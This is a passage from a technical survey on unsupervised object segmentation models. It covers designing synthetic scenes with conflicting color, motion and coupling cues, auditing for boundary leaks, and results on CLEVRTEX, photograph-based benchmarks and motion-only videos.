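- Motion can't be aligned while coupling conflicts, because the rods would have to join cubes that are moving apart.

The other seven combinations are possible. Loose cubes can move in any pattern if the designer gives them suitable starting velocities, and cubes at rest can be joined by rods in any arrangement. When motion and coupling both conflict with the objects, they must follow the same rival map.

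This leaves $7 \times 9 = 63$ of the 81 kinds of scene, since color and texture can still take any of their nine combinations. Removing the 16 with no aligned cue leaves 47. The two impossible combinations are scenes 7 and 9, so the set of nine shrinks to seven if the rods are permanent.

A designer who wants scenes 7 and 9 anyway can let the rods lock only after the video ends, so that the cubes are loose while they slide and rigidly joined during the push. The drawback is that past motion no longer predicts what a push will do. A learner from a world with permanent joints has good reason to expect past motion to predict this, so if it fails in scene 9, the cause may be the change in physics rather than a reliance on motion itself.

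Parts of an object can move together without moving in the same direction. In *GenMatter*, Li, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) show an object turning on its axis whose top and bottom move in opposite directions in the image. The parts of a rigid body share a single rotation and translation, so its motion matches its coupling exactly, but a model that groups pixels by direction alone would still split the turning object. Designers should therefore include rotation in only some scenes. Otherwise, they may mistake a model that groups by direction for one that fails to use motion.

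### Unintended traces of the boundary

Making one cue uninformative does not hide an object's boundary if something else in the scene reveals it. *Tracking Without Re-recognition in Humans and Machines* (2021) recommends synthetic datasets for studying shortcuts because they let designers control spurious correlations between images and labels. But designers can control only the correlations they think of, and rendering introduces several that are easy to miss.

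Lighting is the most obvious cue to object boundaries that remains when every surface has the same material. A gray cube on a gray floor still casts a shadow, and its sides differ in brightness because they face the lamp at different angles. Karazija and colleagues made a version of CLEVRTEX with a single material on all objects and the background, and they list lighting, shadows and perspective as the only visual cues left. This suited their purpose, which was to test whether models could use such cues. Rendering only the albedo, the color of each surface before any light falls on it, removes shadows and shading. CLEVRTEX supplies albedo maps alongside its images.

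Edges where one object hides another are harder to remove. The same pattern looks finer on a distant surface than on a near one, so its grain changes abruptly where a near object overlaps a far one. If the camera moves, near surfaces also shift more than far ones, so even a motionless object stands out from its background. *Learning 3D object-centric representation through prediction* (2024) uses this effect deliberately, moving the camera in small random steps to help the model learn depth. In scene 6, motion is supposed to reveal nothing, so the camera has to stay still.

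Texture seams appear when each object has its own copy of a pattern. Bricks on a cube won't line up with bricks on the floor, and the broken lines trace the cube's outline. The designer can project one continuous pattern across the whole scene from the camera's position, which hides every seam in the first frame. But when an object moves, it carries its piece of the pattern along and the lines break.

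Random noise in which every pixel is independent of its neighbors avoids this problem, because it has no lines to break. But when an object shifts by half a pixel, the renderer has to average pairs of neighboring pixels. This halves their variance, so the moving object looks smoother than its surroundings in every frame. Restricting motion to whole pixels solves this but rules out smooth rotation.

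Moving dots also leak the object's boundary, because an object covers background dots at its front edge and uncovers new ones behind it. Tangemann and colleagues used 500 dots that each last eight frames, so dots constantly appear and vanish all over the picture, which weakens the leak but doesn't remove it. If an object 60 pixels tall moves sideways by 2 pixels per frame in a 256 × 256 pixel image, it covers 120 new pixels each frame, which contain about 0.9 dots on average. All the background dots in that strip disappear, whereas elsewhere only about one in eight does. A model that collects disappearances over many frames could trace the front edge without measuring velocity.

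A model can also use position to tell objects from background. CLEVRTEX places its objects at random within a fixed square on the floor, so anything far outside the square is background.

### An audit for leaks

A designer can check for leaks by training a small classifier to find boundaries without the cue meant to reveal them. The following procedure is a proposal, not an established standard.

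1. Cut small square patches from many scenes. Center half of them on an object boundary and half well away from one.
2. Withhold the intended cue. If only motion should reveal the objects, give the classifier single frames. If only pushes should, give it the video up to the push. If only color should, render the scene with the same average color everywhere.
3. Train a small convolutional network to tell the two kinds of patch apart, and test it on scenes it has not seen.
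4. Require an accuracy close to 50 percent.

With 10,000 test patches, each from a different scene, accuracy at chance level has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, so an accuracy of 52 percent would be strong evidence of a leak. Patches from the same scene are not independent, so taking more of them adds less information than their number suggests.

Chance accuracy could also mean that the classifier is too weak. To check this, the designer should train the same network on fully aligned scenes, where it ought to find boundaries easily. A patch 9 pixels wide can also miss a soft shadow that fades over 30 pixels, so it's worth repeating the audit at several patch sizes.

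Auditing local patches cannot rule out leaks that depend on the whole picture, such as the position of objects on the floor. A simple check for position leaks is to average all the training masks and measure how well the average predicts the masks of new scenes. The 16 kinds of scene with no aligned cue provide a broader check, because the full model should score no better than guessing on them.

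Removing every leak makes scenes look strange. For *Benchmarking mid-level vision with texture-defined 3D objects*, Friedman, O'Connell and colleagues (2022) built moving shapes against a similarly textured backdrop. They expected these scenes to be hard for models, partly because the scenes depart from the statistics of realistic images. A model pretrained on photographs might fail on flat, shadowless noise only because it has never seen anything like it. Designers can check for this by rendering the aligned baseline in the same flat style. If a model fails on the baseline too, it is probably having trouble with the style, and its failure in the other scenes is weak evidence about which cues it uses.

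### Objects made of scattered pixels

Every object so far has been a compact region, but neither theory of objects requires this. How many bits two patches share depends on whether they have the same color or motion, not on how far apart they are, and Brady and colleagues define an object by a set of pixels that need not touch. By both definitions, a hundred dots scattered over the frame that always move together count as an object just as much as a disc does.

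A control world can test whether learners agree. One such world has 400 dots on a black background, with 100 of them labeled as the object. The labeled dots all have the same velocity, and each of the others moves in its own random direction. In the compact version the labeled dots fill a disc, and in the scattered version they are spread over the whole frame. The number of dots, their speeds and the information they share are the same in both. The designer can make intermediate versions by cutting the disc into 4, 16 or 64 pieces and moving them apart.

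A model that finds the disc but misses the scattered dots relies on something besides shared motion, most likely a bias toward grouping neighboring pixels. Convolutional networks have this bias built in because each filter covers a small neighborhood. Models that first cut out a window around each object have it too. If many kinds of network agree on compact objects, the cause may be a bias their designers gave them all rather than the structure of the scenes. The scattered-dot control helps to tell these two causes apart.

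Objects that look scattered also occur in everyday scenes. A bicycle behind a picket fence appears as separate strips that move together, and most people would call it one object. Against a black background, a rigid black frame with white dots would look like the scattered version, and pushing one dot would move them all. A designer can therefore add coupling to this control without breaking any law of physics.

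Many models divide the image into coarse cells and may be unable to separate a labeled dot from an unlabeled one in the same cell, whatever rule they follow. This can spoil the comparison, so the dots in both versions should be at least a cell apart. Scoring dots is also better than scoring pixels, since almost every pixel in a small dot lies on an edge. The adjusted Rand index works for dots without any change because it depends only on which pairs of items are grouped together.

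### What Blender, Kubric and ThreeDWorld let a designer set

Blender alone is enough for color, texture and prescribed motion. A designer can script the materials, lamps and camera, and can animate every piece along any path, even a physically impossible one. For CLEVRTEX, Karazija and colleagues used a script to place the objects, jitter the camera and three lights, and save depth, shadow and surface-direction maps along with the masks.

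*Kubric* connects Blender to PyBullet, a physics simulator. Its example script creates a fixed floor, a lamp, a camera and eight objects. Each object gets a random hue and velocity, and is randomly made metal or non-metal and opaque or transparent. PyBullet computes how the objects fall and collide, and Blender renders the result. Besides masks, the program saves the motion of every pixel, each object's mass and friction, and a list of collisions. Ray tracing makes the images realistic, with soft shadows and reflections, but these are leaks for the present purpose. It can also be several orders of magnitude slower than simpler rendering.

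Coupling is the hardest of the three to control in Kubric. Each simulated object is a rigid body, so its shape determines what is coupled. As of 2022, Kubric did not yet support PyBullet's soft bodies or the constraints a designer would use to join separate bodies. When motion and coupling follow the same map, the designer can make each region of that map a rigid body and paint the other cues on its surface. Otherwise, each small cube has to be its own body, and the designer has to call PyBullet directly to join them. Either way, Kubric's masks show the simulator's bodies, so the designer has to relabel them according to $O$.

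*ThreeDWorld* (Gan, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) introduces an interactive simulation platform that is better suited to pushing. It simulates rigid and deformable objects, cloth and liquids, and lets artificial agents interact with them while it returns images and physical data. CBMM's *ThreeDWorld (TDW) Tutorial* randomizes surface materials and sun angles in some scenes and the objects' physical properties in others, so appearance and physics can be set separately. The documentation in PyPI's *3D simulation environment* also lists the motion of every pixel and albedo images, which are useful for avoiding shadows.

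### Combinations that no dataset seems to cover

Existing datasets cover only a few combinations of cues, and in many videos all the visible cues mark the same boundaries. *Seeing as Humans Do* (Jian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses randomly shaped patches, each with its own texture and smooth path across a background picture. The rooms in *Learning 3D object-centric representation through prediction* contain three objects with random colors, textures and velocities. In both, appearance and motion vary between objects but always change at the same boundaries, so these scenes can't show which cue a model follows.

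A second group makes appearance uninformative, or nearly so, so that motion reveals the object. It includes the dots of Tangemann and colleagues and the moving shapes of Friedman and colleagues. Li and colleagues made 140 videos from 20 shapes and 7 textures, and matched the background to the object in each. Singh, Wu and Ahn (2022) put the same material on all surfaces in MOVi-Tex, one of the datasets in *Simple Unsupervised Object-Centric Learning for Complex and Naturalistic Videos*. The CLEVRTEX variants vary appearance in still images, so they contain no motion.

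*Benchmarking Unsupervised Object Representations for Video Sequences* (2020) comes closer to varying one factor at a time. Its videos contain one to four sprites that move independently, and seven extra test sets isolate difficulties such as guaranteed occlusion or unfamiliar appearance. But there is no rival map, so the sprites are the only candidates for objects.

The largest gap is in scenes with conflicting cues. No dataset found so far deliberately extends regions of color across several objects, or includes an object whose motion suggests separate parts while its color suggests a single whole. The style-transfer images come closest, because the program repaints the whole picture at once and a brushstroke can continue from one object to its neighbor, though only by accident. The other gap is in coupling. Pushing experiments exist, but none of these datasets lets the designer change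 which things are joined without changing their appearance.

The alignment forums don't seem to contain a proposal for such scenes either. The closest idea is the "abstraction thermometer", which Wentworth (2021) calls the holy grail of his project in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*. This would be an algorithm that reliably identifies the abstractions in an environment and represents them in a standard format. It would need calibrating on environments where the right answer is known, and the grid could supply some, provided the designer has specified which cue defines the objects.

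## Still images with textured and camouflaged objects

By 2021, models scored so well on CLEVR and similar datasets that it was hard to compare the models. Karazija and colleagues noticed that these models relied heavily on simple appearance, and built CLEVRTEX to make the task harder. Each of its 50,000 images shows three to ten cubes, spheres, cylinders or monkey heads. The background and every object each get a random material from a catalog of 60 that includes brickwork, forest floor, fabric and metal mesh.

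Each object in CLEVRTEX has a single material, so material is an aligned cue, as color is in CLEVR. But color can vary within a CLEVRTEX object. A brick cube has red patches separated by gray mortar, and a model that treats each patch of color as an object will split the cube into pieces.

There are also five variants. PLAINBG, VARBG, GRASSBG and CAMO contain 20,000 images each, and OOD (short for "out of distribution") contains 10,000.

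| Dataset | Objects | Background | Effect on the cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | One color each | Plain gray | Color is almost perfectly aligned |
| PLAINBG | Random materials | Plain gray | Color varies inside objects only |
| VARBG | One color each | Random material | Color varies in the background only |
| GRASSBG | Random materials | The same mossy grass in every scene | Color varies everywhere, but a model can memorize the background |
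| CLEVRTEX | Random materials | Random material | Color varies everywhere, and material is aligned |
| OOD | 25 new materials and four new shapes | New material | As in CLEVRTEX, but with nothing familiar |
| CAMO | One random material for the whole scene | Same material as the objects | Material is uninformative, which leaves lighting, shadows and perspective |

Material never conflicts with the objects in any of these datasets.

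### How the models scored

Karazija and colleagues trained ten models on CLEVR and on CLEVRTEX, generally with three random seeds each. They tested the models trained on CLEVRTEX on OOD and CAMO without further training. The next table gives the percent mIoU of six models, with the standard deviation over seeds. GNM and SPAIR* cut out a small window around each object, DTI assembles the image from a small library of learned cutouts, and the other three assign pixels to slots directly.

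| Model | CLEVR | CLEVRTEX | OOD | CAMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNM | 59.9 ± 3.7 | 42.3 ± 0.2 | 40.8 ± 0.3 | 17.6 ± 0.7 |
| DTI | 48.7 ± 2.2 | 33.8 ± 1.3 | 32.6 ± 1.1 | 27.5 ± 1.6 |
| IODINE | 45.1 ± 17.9 | 29.2 ± 0.8 | 26.3 ± 0.9 | 17.5 ± 0.8 |
| Slot Attention | 36.6 ± 24.8 | 22.6 ± 2.1 | 21.0 ± 1.6 | 19.8 ± 1.4 |
| MONet | 30.7 ± 14.9 | 19.8 ± 1.0 | 19.3 ± 0.4 | 10.5 ± 0.4 |
| SPAIR* | 66.0 ± 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

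All six models did worse on CLEVRTEX than on CLEVR. SPAIR*, the best of them on CLEVR, labeled everything on CLEVRTEX as background. (The published definition of mIoU counts the background, so this should score a little above zero. The code probably treats such outputs as a special case.) Slot Attention's mIoU fell from 36.6 to 22.6, but this drop is smaller than the spread between its runs on CLEVR, so mIoU alone is weak evidence that texture hurt it. Its ARI-FG is clearer evidence, because it fell from 95.9 to 62.4 percent with a spread of about 2 points on each dataset.

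Unfamiliar materials and shapes made little difference on OOD, where every model in the table stayed within three points of its CLEVRTEX score. This makes OOD a useful control for CAMO, where the materials and shapes are familiar but GNM lost more than half of its score, MONet 47 percent and IODINE 40 percent. Scores probably fell because the objects and the floor in each CAMO scene are all made of the same material. DTI did best on CAMO, possibly because it can fit the outline of each cutout to a faint object.

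Slot Attention lost less than three points on CAMO, but this is weak evidence that it never depended on differences in material, because its score was already low enough to come from dividing the image by position. Suppose a model with 11 slots divides the image into 11 equal tiles, and an object covers 4 percent of the image. If the object lies inside one tile, its intersection over union is $0.04 / 0.091$, or about 0.44. If it straddles two tiles equally, its intersection over union is $0.02 / 0.111$, or about 0.18. A model that divided every image this way, whatever its contents, could therefore score around 20 percent.

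ARI-FG is even easier to raise in this way, because it ignores how much background each tile contains. MarioNette, another model in the benchmark, learned to tile CLEVRTEX images with blobs of color and scored 38.3 percent on ARI-FG but only 10.5 percent on mIoU. Slot Attention scored higher on CAMO, with an ARI-FG of 57.5 percent, but that doesn't show that it detected the camouflaged objects.

Karazija and colleagues examined the masks on CAMO and found that the models that partly worked on CLEVRTEX tended to use different slots for lighter and darker parts of the scene, as a model that groups by color would. When everything has the same material, the largest differences in brightness are often between the lit and shaded sides of one object, or between lit floor and floor in shadow. Brightness is therefore partly misleading as a cue to object boundaries, even though the designers only meant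 to make material uninformative.

Karazija and colleagues used CAMO only for testing, although it comes with its own training images. These models trained on scenes where materials differed, so training did little to make them learn from shadows or perspective. Their CAMO results therefore don't show what they could have learned by training on CAMO.

### Texture on the objects or behind them

PLAINBG and VARBG have texture in different places, so comparing them should show whether textured objects or textured backgrounds cause the difficulty. The scores below are mIoU in percent.

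| Model | PLAINBG | VARBG | GRASSBG |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNM | 26.5 | 49.8 | 53.2 |
| DTI | 36.0 | 38.8 | 37.7 |
| IODINE | 23.8 | 39.9 | 25.8 |
| Slot Attention | omitted | 62.6 | 12.9 |
| MONet | 38.7 | 23.7 | 21.3 |

The published PLAINBG entries for Slot Attention and SPAIR* are identical on mIoU, ARI-FG and reconstruction error. This is probably a copying error, so neither entry is safe to use. The variants also have less than half as many images as CLEVRTEX, and their scores have no reported spread over seeds, so small differences mean little.

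Slot Attention scored 62.6 percent on VARBG, almost three times its score on CLEVRTEX, although its reconstruction error was nearly the same (257 and 254). So it can find objects against a complicated background that it reconstructs badly, as long as each object has one color. The VARBG score is also higher than its average on CLEVR, but the CLEVR runs varied so much that this could be luck.

Karazija and colleagues conclude that a consistent appearance within objects helps models learn. The results for GNM, DTI and IODINE support this, since all three did better on VARBG than on PLAINBG, but MONet did much worse. Without the two suspect entries, four models did better on each variant. Some models seem to have as much trouble with a varied background as with varied objects.

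Results on GRASSBG were also mixed. The fixed background helped GNM, which models the background separately and could learn what the grass looks like. Three of the five models that assign pixels directly, including Slot Attention and IODINE, had a lower mIoU on GRASSBG than on CLEVRTEX, although Karazija and colleagues describe this group as doing slightly better on GRASSBG.

### Why reconstruction favors color

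On CLEVRTEX, models with better reconstructions tended to have worse masks, even though all of these models learn by reconstructing the image. MONet had the lowest reconstruction error of the ten models, at 146 compared with GNM's 383, but GNM's mIoU was more than twice as high. Apart from SPAIR*, the three models with the highest errors (DTI, GNM and IODINE) had the three best sets of masks. eMORL's developers later retrained it for CLEVRTEX, which raised its mIoU from 12.6 to 30.2 percent and its error from 318 to 347.

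A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose an image contains two objects, each half black (0) and half white (1), and a model has two slots, each of which can paint only one shade. If the model groups pixels by shade, one slot paints all the black halves and the other paints all the white halves. The reconstruction is perfect and costs nothing. If the model groups pixels by object, each slot has to cover black and white pixels with a single shade $s$, at an average squared error of

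$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0 - s)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - s)^2.$$

The best choice is $s = 0.5$, which costs 0.25 per pixel. Training on reconstruction error therefore pushes this model away from the objects.

Grouping pixels by object can give a lower error if the objects differ enough in shade. Let $d$ be the difference between the two shades inside each object, and let $D$ be the difference between the average shades of the two objects. Grouping by object gives a squared error of $d^2/4$ per pixel. Putting the two darker halves in one slot and the two lighter halves in the other gives $D^2/4$. Of these two groupings, grouping by object has the lower error only when $D$ is larger than $d$. For example, if one object has shades 0.1 and 0.3 and the other has shades 0.7 and 0.9, the error is 0.01 when grouping by object and 0.09 when grouping by light and dark halves.

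In CLEVR, $d$ is close to zero apart from shading, and $D$ is usually large. CLEVRTEX makes $d$ much larger. CAMO brings $D$ close to zero but keeps the patterns and the shading, so grouping by object saves almost nothing.

Slots in real models can reconstruct more than one shade. If they could reconstruct any pattern perfectly, both groupings would have zero reconstruction error, so the error would favor neither. In practice, the models produced blurry or flat versions of CLEVRTEX images, so the error still somewhat favors grouping by color.

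GNM seems to do well by ignoring texture. Karazija and colleagues suggest that ignoring confusing details may help more than representing them. They attribute GNM's masks to its windows, which force each object to be compact, and to its simple background model. A window stops a slot from collecting dark patches all over the image, even when that would reduce reconstruction error. But the windows also make GNM weaker evidence for natural abstractions, because its designers built in the assumption that objects are compact.

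### Masks from the slots or from a separate network

The example also left out how much information it takes to describe a shape. A slot that renders every black patch in an image has a simple color but a complicated outline. That complexity matters only if the slot has to store the outline.

In *Inductive Biases for Object-Centric Representations in the Presence of Complex Textures*, Papa, Winther and Dittadi compared two models that produce object masks differently. They used style transfer to give the objects in CLEVR and Multi-dSprites images textures based on Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. In Slot Attention, each slot produces both the mask and the colors of its part of the image. In MONet, an attention network produces the masks directly from the image, and a second network compresses each masked region into a slot and reconstructs the region from it. The second network also predicts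 a mask from the slot, and the training loss penalizes differences between the two masks, but the final image uses only the attention network's mask.

With standard settings, MONet divided the images mainly by color. One slot often held fragments of several distant objects of the same color, while each object was spread over several slots. Papa and colleagues call this hyper-segmentation. It differs from over-segmentation, in which a model splits one object across several slots but doesn't mix objects within a slot. In the example above, grouping the black and white halves by shade would be hyper-segmentation.

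Slot Attention blurred the textures and sometimes split an object, but it did not combine fragments from across the scene. Its adjusted Rand index was significantly higher than MONet's, although MONet reconstructed the images considerably better. MONet and GNM showed the same trade-off between segmentation and reconstruction on CLEVRTEX.

Papa and colleagues then tried to fix each model's weakness. For MONet, they varied the capacity of both networks and the weights in the training loss, hoping to improve the masks by giving up some detail. The best version produced blurrier images and a higher Rand index but still hyper-segmented. For Slot Attention, they added layers and channels to the encoder and decoder. Both its reconstructions and masks improved, so blur is evidently not necessary for finding objects.

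They conclude that models should use a single module for shape and appearance. The mechanism is plausible, because a scattered mask places very little burden on MONet's slots but a heavy one on Slot Attention's. The CLEVRTEX results are also consistent with it. Like Slot Attention, IODINE decodes shape and color from the same slot, and its ARI-FG there was 59.5 percent, close to Slot Attention's 62.4 and well above MONet's 36.7. But MONet and Slot Attention differ in many other ways, such as whether they find objects one at a time or all at once. A stronger test would change only the source of the masks within one model.

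Papa and colleagues also tested whether shorter slots would prevent hyper-segmentation, since a short slot has less room for a complicated outline. They varied the number of values in each slot, using two seeds per size, and found that this helped far less than changing the architecture. Larger slots improved the reconstructions of both models but made MONet's masks worse. Slot Attention's masks hardly changed until the slots reached 256 values on CLEVR or 512 on Multi-dSprites, when training became unstable.

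This result is consistent with the theorem by Brady and colleagues, which also requires a compositional decoder and assumes that the slots are the only route from the image to the reconstruction. MONet's separate masks provide a second route. Still, the result suggests that limiting slot size alone is not enough to make these models find objects.

Papa and colleagues also ran the property-prediction test of Dittadi and colleagues, using only properties that the new textures did not change. Across all the models, the Rand index correlated strongly with how well each property could be predicted, while reconstruction error correlated much less. Evidently, a model can reconstruct an image well without representing its objects in a usable form.

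### Photographs with simpler colors and shapes

Texture is only one difference between CLEVR and the real world. In 2022, Yang and Yang, in *Promising or Elusive?*, set out to measure which differences matter by altering photographs one property at a time. They defined four measures of difficulty:

- *Object color gradient* is the average strength of the brightness edges inside an object, leaving out its border.
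- *Object shape concavity* is $1 - A/H$, where $A$ is the object's area and $H$ is the area of the smallest convex shape that contains it.
- *Inter-object color similarity* is $1 - \bar{c}/(255\sqrt{3})$, where $\bar{c}$ is the average distance between the objects' mean colors. The divisor is the distance from black to white.
- *Inter-object shape variation* is the average difference between the diagonals of the objects' bounding boxes.

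The first and third measures closely resemble $d$ and $D$ in the two-object example. Photographs had stronger color gradients inside objects, and their objects tended to be more alike in color, both of which make grouping by object harder.

Yang and Yang (2024) extended the study in *Benchmarking and Analysis of Unsupervised Object Segmentation from Real-World Single Images* and published full tables of scores. In the main experiments they used real images from YCB (household items), ScanNet (indoor scenes) and COCO (everyday photographs). They cropped each image to 128 × 128 pixels, kept those with two to six objects, and painted the background black. They then made altered versions of each dataset and trained every model from scratch three times on each version.

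Their main score is average precision (AP), which is higher when a model finds more of the objects and proposes fewer false ones. A predicted mask counts as correct if its intersection over union with a true mask is above 0.5. On CLEVR with a black background, Slot Attention scored 91.7 percent and IODINE 82.8. The table gives AP in percent for COCO.

| Change to the objects | MONet | IODINE | Slot Attention |
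|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8 ± 2.0 | 4.0 ± 1.2 | 0.8 ± 0.3 |
| Fill each with its average color | 34.5 ± 7.2 | 42.8 ± 14.7 | 7.2 ± 1.9 |
| Make each outline convex | 8.7 ± 3.2 | 4.2 ± 0.4 | 2.6 ± 1.0 |
| Give each a distinctive texture | 80.0 ± 9.4 | 40.8 ± 12.7 | 31.8 ± 17.8 |
| Make sizes more equal | 14.5 ± 0.6 | 5.5 ± 1.0 | 4.4 ± 1.1 |
| Make all four changes | 76.2 ± 3.0 | 81.4 ± 3.4 | 83.7 ± 4.7 |

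The photographs contain enough information to find the objects. Mask R-CNN, which is trained on hand-drawn masks, scored 46.0 percent on the unaltered images. The models trained without labels mostly failed to use this information, even though the black background already separated the objects from their surroundings.

Changing the colors helped much more than changing the shapes. MONet's AP rose from 11.8 to 80.0 percent when each object received a distinctive texture, and adding the other three changes did not raise it further. Slot Attention was more sensitive to shape. On YCB, its AP rose from 9.2 to 19.1 percent with convex outlines and to 28.9 percent with more equal sizes. On COCO, its AP was 51.8 percent after the other three changes and rose to 83.7 percent when the sizes were also made more equal.

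Slot Attention still scored only 7.2 percent when every object was a single flat color. Flat objects can be nearly the same color as their neighbors. If two objects' shades differ by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, painting both with their average gives a squared error of only 0.0025 per pixel, so separating them reduces the error very little. New textures help because they increase the difference between objects.

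The textures also gave the models a new shortcut. Yang and Yang took them from only six images, chosen to look distinct, so a model could learn the six patterns and use them to label pixels. Making all four changes turns a photograph into something close to CLEVR, with solid convex shapes of similar size in contrasting colors, so it's not surprising that the models recovered. The experiment is good evidence that color and, to a lesser degree, shape explain the models' failure on photographs, but their success on the altered images is weak evidence that they can find objects in any other way.

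Restoring the original backgrounds made the task harder still. On COCO, Slot Attention's AP fell to 0.0 percent and IODINE's to 0.1 percent, and even Mask R-CNN reached only 11.3 percent. Yang and Yang then replaced each background with its average color and left the objects unchanged. Slot Attention now found the background in 99.7 percent of images, but its AP on the objects was only 8.2 percent. Evidently, a model can separate objects from the background and still mostly fail to separate them from one another.

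### Features from pretrained networks

The models described so far date from 2016 to 2021 and learned from raw pixels alone. Many newer models start with features from a network already trained on a large collection of photographs. In *Slot Attention with Re-Initialization and Self-Distillation*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared five such models on CLEVRTEX, all using a small version of DINOv2, a network that learns from photographs without labels. Their own model is DIAS. All scores are in percent.

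| Model | ARI-FG | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| SLATE | 87.4 ± 1.7 | 43.3 ± 2.4 |
| SPOT | 77.1 ± 0.7 | 46.4 ± 0.6 |
| DINOSAUR | 89.4 ± 0.3 | 52.8 ± 5.2 |
| SlotDiffusion | 82.7 ± 1.6 | 53.4 ± 0.8 |
| DIAS | 80.5 ± 0.7 | 62.4 ± 0.2 |

Even the lowest mIoU here is slightly above GNM's 42.3 percent, the highest in the 2021 benchmark. DIAS improves on the others partly by removing spare slots. When a scene has fewer objects than slots, the extra slots take some of the pixels and split objects into parts. DIAS merges slots that have become very similar, then divides the image again among the remaining ones. It also trains the first round of attention to match the last, which is usually more accurate. DIAS has a lower ARI-FG than DINOSAUR but a much higher mIoU, so which model ranks higher still depends on the score.

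Pretrained features probably account for a good part of the progress since 2021, but the comparison can't show how much. The newer models also used larger images (about 256 × 256 pixels, four times as many pixels as in the 2021 benchmark) and filled and decoded their slots differently. Isolating the effect of the features would require training the same model at the same resolution with and without them.

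The earlier arithmetic suggests one reason the features could help. Brick and mortar have very different pixel values, but a pretrained network's features for a patch also depend on its surroundings, so they may be similar for brick and mortar because both belong to a brick surface. If the model groups or reconstructs those features instead of pixels, $d$ becomes smaller while $D$ stays large, and grouping by object has a lower loss.

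The benefit doesn't carry over to every kind of image. Yang and Yang found that DINOSAUR had clear difficulty with objects on black backgrounds, including simple synthetic ones, which look very different from the photographs used to train its feature extractor. On COCO images with their backgrounds restored, it reached an ARI-FG of 51.1 percent but an AP of only 1.7 percent. It often split objects when it had more slots than it needed and tended to break the background into pieces.

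A model could also score well on CLEVRTEX by using a new shortcut. Every object there has one material, so a model could recognize materials and group by them without representing objects as such. Testing on CAMO could detect this shortcut, because grouping by material would merge the whole scene. The comparison by Zhao and colleagues covers CLEVRTEX and two collections of photographs, but not CAMO. If DIAS lost most of its 62.4 percent score on CAMO, as GNM did with its own score, the most likely explanation would be that pretraining had replaced grouping by color with grouping by material. If DIAS kept most of its score, it would have to be using something else, such as shading or shape.

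## Videos in which only motion shows the object

When everything in a still image has the same material, a model has little besides shading and outline to help it find the objects. A video adds motion. People group elements that move together, a principle called common fate, which is why a camouflaged animal becomes easy to see once it moves. Videos can therefore test whether a model still finds objects when their appearance is unhelpful but their motion is intact.

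### Sprites filled with photographs

*Benchmarking Unsupervised Object Representations for Video Sequences* includes an early attempt at such videos. Its plain dataset, VMDS, consists of ten-frame videos of single-colored sprites that drift along curved paths. A second dataset, texVMDS, keeps the same kinds of shapes, sizes and paths but fills each sprite with a piece of a random photograph. The background is a piece of another photograph that slides in a straight line.

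Four of the tested models could run on both datasets. MONet treats each frame separately. ViMON extends MONet by passing each slot's mask and memory on to the next frame. OP3 extends IODINE with a network that predicts how the slots will move and interact, and SCALOR tracks objects inside small windows. The benchmark also includes k-means clustering of pixel colors as a crude baseline.

The threshold for a correct mask is again an intersection over union of 0.5. Tracking accuracy is 100 percent minus the rates of missed objects, false masks and identity switches, all relative to the number of true masks. The "found" columns give the percentage of objects that a model detected in at least 80 percent of their frames.

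| Model | Accuracy, VMDS | Accuracy, texVMDS | Found, VMDS | Found, texVMDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means on color | −3.3 | −99.5 | 98.3 | 25.3 |
| MONet | 49.4 | −73.3 | 74.2 | 16.0 |
| ViMON | 86.8 | −85.5 | 86.2 | 24.2 |
| OP3 | 91.7 | −110.4 | 96.8 | 16.5 |
| SCALOR | 74.1 | −99.2 | 67.9 | 6.5 |

Every model had a negative accuracy on texVMDS, which is worse than the 0 that a model would get by reporting no objects. None of them found more objects than k-means, which does not use motion. They often used several slots for one sprite or for the background, and the splits mostly followed changes in color.

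Two further tests changed the colors of plain sprites. Giving all the sprites in a video the same color hurt every model, especially OP3, but gradually changing each sprite's color during the video hurt none of them. The models therefore seem to need color differences between objects within a frame, but not constant colors over time.

The poor results of ViMON and OP3 are a little surprising, because both models predict upcoming frames, which should reward them for grouping things that move together. A likely reason is that they could hardly reproduce the photographs. OP3's reconstruction error rose from 4.3 on VMDS to 132.8 on texVMDS. A blurry patch looks much the same after it shifts by a pixel, so a model that produces blurry patches gains little from predicting the motion correctly.

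In texVMDS, the edge where two photographs meet can be visible in a still frame, so motion is not quite the only cue. The models used neither cue well, but if a model had succeeded, it would have been hard to tell whether it relied on motion or on these edges.

### One material for the whole scene

Singh and colleagues had more success with a model called STEVE. Like the earlier model SAVi, it updates its slots from frame to frame with a form of Slot Attention. The two models differ mainly in their decoders. SAVi decodes each slot into its own picture and mask, then blends the results. STEVE converts the image into a sequence of codes, one for each patch of 4 × 4 pixels, and trains a transformer to predict each code from all the slots and the codes before it.

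STEVE's developers tested it on two datasets of their own with difficult textures. CATERTex combines the shapes and materials of CLEVRTEX with movements from an older video dataset, CATER. Each object has its own material, so both material and motion align with object boundaries. MOVi-Tex is closer to a test of motion alone, because all surfaces in a scene have the same material. Its training videos contain three to ten objects and draw on 240 banded and chequered textures.

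STEVE had a much higher ARI-FG than SAVi and OP3 on both datasets. The two older models typically divided the image into fixed patches, whatever it contained. A more flexible version of SAVi's decoder did not fix this.

SLATE uses the same type of decoder as STEVE but trains on single images. STEVE did better on all six synthetic datasets, with an especially large gap on MOVi-Tex. The gap remained even when STEVE saw only one frame at test time. A single frame contains no motion, so STEVE must have been using other cues in the image, such as shadows, shading or breaks in the pattern. It may have learned to use these cues by training on moving objects. Motion would then be useful in training, but MOVi-Tex scores still wouldn't measure how well a model segments by motion.

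Singh and colleagues also tested STEVE on MOVi-Tex scenes with grid and grooved textures not used in training. It performed worse on these, although it performed well on scenes with more objects than the training scenes had. The researchers suspect that the convolutional network at the front of the model produced poor features for unfamiliar textures because it had trained on only 240 textures.

If STEVE had learned to group by motion and could measure the motion of new textures, those textures shouldn't matter. The drop could therefore mean that it groups partly by texture, or that it groups by motion but can't measure the motion of new textures. Telling these explanations apart requires a model with separate parts for measuring motion and for grouping.

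### From rendered videos to moving dots

Tangemann and colleagues built models of this kind. In each, a motion estimator turns the video into maps of local motion, and a small segmentation network turns the maps into a mask of the moving object. The segmentation network never receives the pixels, so color can affect it only through the motion estimates.

The segmentation network was trained on 901 realistic three-second Kubric videos, each showing one scanned everyday object moving in front of a moving background. The network learned from the true masks, while the motion estimator stayed fixed. This training was repeated for each motion estimator, always with the same segmentation architecture.

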